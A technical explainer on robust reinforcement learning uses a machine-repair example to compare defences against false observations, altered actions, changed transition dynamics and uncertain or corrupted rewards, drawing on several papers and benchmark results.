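An owner who ignores the gauge and always services the machine gets 7.5 if it is working but nothing if it is broken, because he never repairs it. Can another policy guarantee more from a broken machine?

The adversary can keep the gauge on Working forever, so no memoryless policy can guarantee more than it would get by always acting as if the gauge showed Working. We therefore only need to compare policies that ignore the gauge. A deterministic policy of this kind guarantees 0 from Broken, because the owner either never repairs the machine or does nothing but repair it. Running with probability 0.63 and repairing with probability 0.37 at every step guarantees about 3.25 from Broken. But it guarantees only 5.19 from Working, so neither policy is best from both states.

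Zhang and colleagues prove with a three-state example that the best memoryless policy may have to be random, and that there may be no memoryless policy that is optimal in every state. The reason is similar to the one for kernels that link different states, except that here the link constrains the planner, who must use the same mix of actions in all true states that look alike.

Memory would help the owner. If he services the machine and earns nothing, he can infer that it is broken, whatever the gauge shows.

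### Training against false observations

For a fixed policy, finding the worst false observations is an ordinary MDP for the adversary. Its "actions" in state s are the false states in B(s), and the value of the policy satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') ].

A second neural network can therefore learn the attack by reinforcement learning. ATLA (Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries) alternates between updating the policy and updating this attacker, much as RARL does with an opponent that applies forces. A variant, ATLA-SA, also gives the policy a memory of 100 steps so it can detect a persistent error.

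Zhang and colleagues instead make the policy less sensitive to small changes in what it sees. They prove that false observations lower the value of a policy by at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |r| × D,

where D is the largest total-variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in a true state and in an allowed false one. For γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the constant is 182. To promise a loss below 1, D would have to be below 0.0055, so the bound is far too loose to certify most policies. It does suggest what to penalise in training, and Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the action distributions at nearby states. In ten environments, from Atari games to simulated robots, they report much better returns under strong attacks. Simply training on attacked observations had often made learning unstable or given little protection. In the game Pong, where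 returns range from −21 to 21, an earlier attempt had raised the return under attack only from −21 to −5.

This approach works best when neighbouring states need similar actions. A steering command, for example, shouldn't depend much on a two-centimetre error in position, except perhaps beside a wall. The machine's two states, however, need different commands, so any policy that treats them alike earns a lower return.

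Training against particular attacks also doesn't show whether a stronger attack exists. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass the whole set of possible inputs through the network at once and penalise the size of the resulting set of actions. They could formally verify the trained policies for input perturbations up to nine times larger than with standard training. This guarantee covers perturbed inputs, so it doesn't extend to a transition kernel outside the verified model.

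### When the machine does something else

A perturbed action lies between a false observation and a changed kernel. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines two models. In the probabilistic model, an adversary takes control with probability ρ at each step and picks the worst action b. If the policy chose a, the next-state distribution is

(1 − ρ) P(· | s, a) + ρ P(· | s, b).

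This is again a mixture of rows that the agent's actions produce. It has the same form as the contamination set, except that the adversary can't choose an arbitrary row. Each mixture lies within total-variation distance ρ of the intended row, which is why *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes the model as closely related to total-variation sets. The adversary's action also changes the reward, which a set of kernels alone doesn't represent.

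Suppose an adversary replaces 10% of the owner's commands. The worst replacement for a working machine is a needless repair, and for a broken machine it is any command other than repair. With p = 0.1, running guarantees 7.76 and servicing guarantees 6.75. A contamination set with the same ρ would let the adversary raise the breakdown probability of a run to 0.19, but replacing a command can only lower that probability, because no command makes a breakdown more likely than running does.

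Running the machine ranks above servicing it for every ρ below 1, so this kind of robustness never makes the owner service it. If p is really 0.3, he loses 0.79 by running it.

The probabilistic model covers some false observations. If the gauge is wrong on a random 10% of readings, the owner repairs a working machine or runs a broken one 10% of the time, which is what the action adversary does. The guarantee of 7.76 therefore also holds for this gauge, but not if the adversary can falsify every reading.

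The other model, called noisy, suits continuous actions such as motor torques. With a noise level of 0.1, the motor receives 90% of the policy's torque plus 10% of the adversary's. The probabilistic model always has a deterministic, stationary optimal policy, but in the noisy model the optimal policy generally has to be random. Because the outcome need not be linear in the combined torque, the adversary may be able to exploit a predictable choice.

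If we define the action as the one the policy chose, any perturbation of actions looks like a changed transition kernel. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies action noise as a change in the transition dynamics. A planner can include this noise in a robust MDP by adding the mixed transition rows to the uncertainty set and lowering the rewards to match.

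### Why uncertain rewards are easier to handle

Let N(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Its return is

Σ N(s, a) r(s, a), with the sum over all states and actions.

N depends on the policy and the kernel but not on the rewards, so the return is linear in the rewards. It is nonlinear in the kernel because transition probabilities are multiplied together over time. Grand-Clément writes the values of a stationary policy as the sum over t of γᵗLᵗr, where L is the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under the policy. Each term contains the reward r once and L, which depends on the kernel, t times.

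In the machine example, when p = 0.1, always running is worth 8.59 times the pay per run, so each cut of 0.1 in pay lowers the value by 0.86. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the value by 1.06, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers it by only 0.83.

For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the rewards, so the worst rewards are easy to find. Minimising a linear function over a convex set is a convex problem, even if the set links the rewards of different states. The corresponding problem is NP-hard when the set links the transition kernels of different states.

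The planner's problem is convex too. Instead of choosing a policy directly, he can choose the numbers N(s, a), which must be non-negative and satisfy one linear equation per state:

Σₐ N(s', a) = p₀(s') + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) N(s, a),

where p₀ is the starting distribution and the sum on the right is over s and a. For every reward function the return is linear in N, so the minimum over reward functions is concave in N, and an optimiser can maximise it without getting stuck at a local maximum. If the reward set has flat faces, the whole problem is a linear program. No rectangularity is necessary.

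Suppose the owner has p = 0.1 and doesn't know which of two contracts applies. Under the first, a run pays 1 and a service pays 0.6. Under the second, both pay 0.8. Always running guarantees 6.88, and always servicing guarantees 6.00. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss each time guarantees 7.40, because running earns enough under the first contract and servicing reduces breakdowns under the second. Randomising helps for the same reason it does with linked rows in an s-rectangular set.

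This easy treatment needs a known kernel. If both rewards and transitions are uncertain, the difficulty of the transition problem remains.

### Robustness as a penalty

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) express the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty as a difference between penalties. Regularisation means subtracting a penalty from the objective during planning or training. It is common in reinforcement learning, where the penalty often discourages a policy from settling on one action too soon.

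Suppose that the rewards in state s can differ from their nominal values by a vector of length at most α, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. The adversary reduces the expected reward most by pointing the error against the action probabilities, which lowers it by

α ‖π(· | s)‖.

The penalty depends only on the policy. It equals α for a deterministic policy and α/√A for one that picks among A actions with equal probability. With two equally good settings and α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 per step if the policy always picks the same setting and about 0.07 if it tosses a coin, because the two rewards can't both be wrong by the full 0.1.

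If the rows of the kernel can also differ from their nominal values, by a total length of at most β in each state, the penalty becomes

α ‖π(· | s)‖ + βγ ‖V‖ ‖π(· | s)‖.

The new term includes the value function because an error in the transition probabilities affects expected return only through the values of the states it shifts probability between. V is the robust value function, which depends on the penalty, so the planner has to solve for both together.

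The machine shows the same effect without any norms. Let G be the gap in value between Working and Broken. For an owner who always runs the machine,

V(Working) = 1 + 0.9[V(Working) − pG].

If p rises from 0.1 to 0.204, we can write this as

V(Working) = (1 − 0.9 × 0.104 × G) + 0.9[V(Working) − 0.1G].

This is the equation for the old p with a lower reward. At p = 0.204 the gap G is 1.36, so the rise in p is equivalent to cutting the reward for a run by 0.127. Either change makes running worth 7.5, the same as servicing. If only a quarter of repairs succeed instead of half, the same rise in p leaves a gap of 1.97, and the equivalent reward cut grows to 0.184. A penalty for reward uncertainty alone would stay the same, because it does not depend on how long a broken machine stays broken.

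Derman and colleagues' formula uses ‖V‖ where the machine example uses a gap between values, because the rows in their uncertainty set need not sum to one. Adding 1 to every reward would raise every value by 10 and increase their penalty, although no real kernel error would become more harmful.

Their convergence proof also requires β to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), which is about 0.0001 for 10,000 states and γ = 0.99. A further condition effectively requires β to be no larger than the smallest nominal transition probability in the state. Servicing never breaks the machine in Working, so that probability is zero there and no positive radius is allowed.

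The method is attractive because it is fast. In a test by Derman and colleagues on a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a robust method that solved a minimisation at every update. Both gave the same values. The comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's speed advantage, because the robust method used a general solver instead of the fast sorting or bisection methods described earlier.

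The result also implies that penalties on the policy alone, including the entropy bonus in SAC, correspond to reward uncertainty and do not cover uncertain dynamics. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a later version of the paper, repeats this point. Eysenbach and Levine (2022) did relate entropy bonuses to transition robustness, but Derman and colleagues describe that relation as weak and specific to certain uncertainty sets.

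### An uncertain reward and a corrupted record

So far the uncertainty has been about the true reward. If a run really pays 0.85 instead of 1, an owner who runs the machine earns less, even if he never changes his policy. With a corrupted reward signal, the run still pays 1 and only the record is wrong.

A perturbed reward can't affect a policy that has stopped learning. Chen and colleagues therefore had to perturb rewards during training and then test the resulting policies on the normal task. They applied most other perturbations to finished policies. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* compares perturbing training rewards to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a program learns from.

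The damage can be permanent if learning then stops. Suppose the books show 0.85 for every run at p = 0.1. Running appears to be worth 7.30, so the owner switches to servicing and gives up 1.09. Random errors with an average of zero would cancel out over many runs, because the return is linear in the reward, but a constant bias remains however much data he collects.

An owner who knows that the books are wrong by at most 0.15 can treat the error as reward uncertainty and plan for every possible pay within 0.15 of the recorded one. He would still service the machine in this example, since the worst pay in that range is 0.70. Planning this way protects his guarantee, but he needs a correct record to recover the lost 1.09.

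### Does robustness to one threat carry over to another?

The cleanest comparison of threats tests one policy and changes only the disturbance. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate such results from *Robust Gymnasium* for the two-legged HalfCheetah. The policy was trained without noise using PPO, a standard algorithm, and its normal return was 5,751.

| Random noise added to | Return at standard deviation 0.10 | Return at standard deviation 0.15 |
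|---|---|---|
| Observations | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | 3,790 | 3,072 |

At the lower noise level, observation noise reduced the return by 84% and action noise reduced it by 34%. The two had the same standard deviation, but observations and actions have different units, so the disturbances weren't necessarily equally strong. Policies trained with noisy rewards in the same experiments scored 6,812 and 6,351 in a clean test. Reward noise may sometimes help training, but this comparison is between separately trained policies, so it doesn't measure how well one policy withstands a changed reward.

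Tests show that a robust method's intended purpose does not reliably predict which perturbations it handles well. Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust and two ordinary methods under 44 perturbations, each from a single source. Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomisation with SAC did best under both changed dynamics and delayed execution. ATLA-SA with PPO, which trains against false observations, did best under both perturbed observations and perturbed actions.

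The mixture formulas would suggest that second pairing, because both threats make the agent take the wrong action in an unchanged world. But the experiment doesn't test this explanation. ATLA-SA also had a memory, and of the other methods that learn in a simulator, only plain ATLA trained for as long.

Chen and colleagues then combined several disturbances. They tested ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest method that learns from fixed data, on the Hopper and on a robot arm that pushes objects. Both methods were designed for perturbed observations, and changed dynamics lowered their scores the most in both tasks. Delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds on the Hopper, where a late action makes the robot fall. With all the disturbances together, both methods scored less than half of what they normally do.

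Even different disturbances of what the agent sees can require different defences. Wibowo and colleagues compare methods for learning from camera images on tasks with a simulated robot hand, using results from a benchmark called RL-ViGen. Under the hardest settings, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate when colours changed and 81% when the camera moved. Another, SGQN, lost 64% and 43%. (They read the normal success rates off published graphs, so these losses are approximate.)

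The size of an image change is also a poor measure of its harm. Chen and colleagues tested a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and instructions. The model kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur but barely reduced performance. An allowed set B(s) that contains all images within a fixed pixel distance of the original would therefore include many harmless changes and might leave out a harmful one.

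Robustness can carry over to new tasks when the kind of perturbation stays the same. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) trained a robot model on eight tasks with five kinds of perturbation, using ten demonstrations per task, and tested it on other tasks with the same five kinds. The model's average robustness score on those other tasks was 70.1%, compared with 28.0% to 47.9% for existing models. Its score was 91.7% for changes in the robot's state but 20.8% for changes in the camera's calibration. These tests don't show whether training on one kind of perturbation protects against another.

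The experiments support claims of robustness only against the disturbances tested. The theory supports somewhat broader claims, since some defences also cover part of a related threat, but none of them repairs a corrupted reward record. The table shows what each defence is designed to cover, within its radius or allowed set.

| Defence | False observations | Altered actions | Changed kernel | Different true rewards |
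|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP with a set of kernels | No | Their effect on transitions, if the set includes it | Yes | No |
| Domain randomisation of the dynamics | No | No | On average over the range, without a guarantee | No |
| Training against false observations | Yes, but with a proof only if the policy is verified | No guarantee | No | No |
| Probabilistic action-robust MDP | Only if readings are false at random and rarely enough | Yes | Only changes that replacing actions could cause | No |
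| Reward-robust MDP or policy penalty | No | No | No | Yes |
| Twice-regularised MDP | No | No guarantee | Yes, for small sets | Yes |
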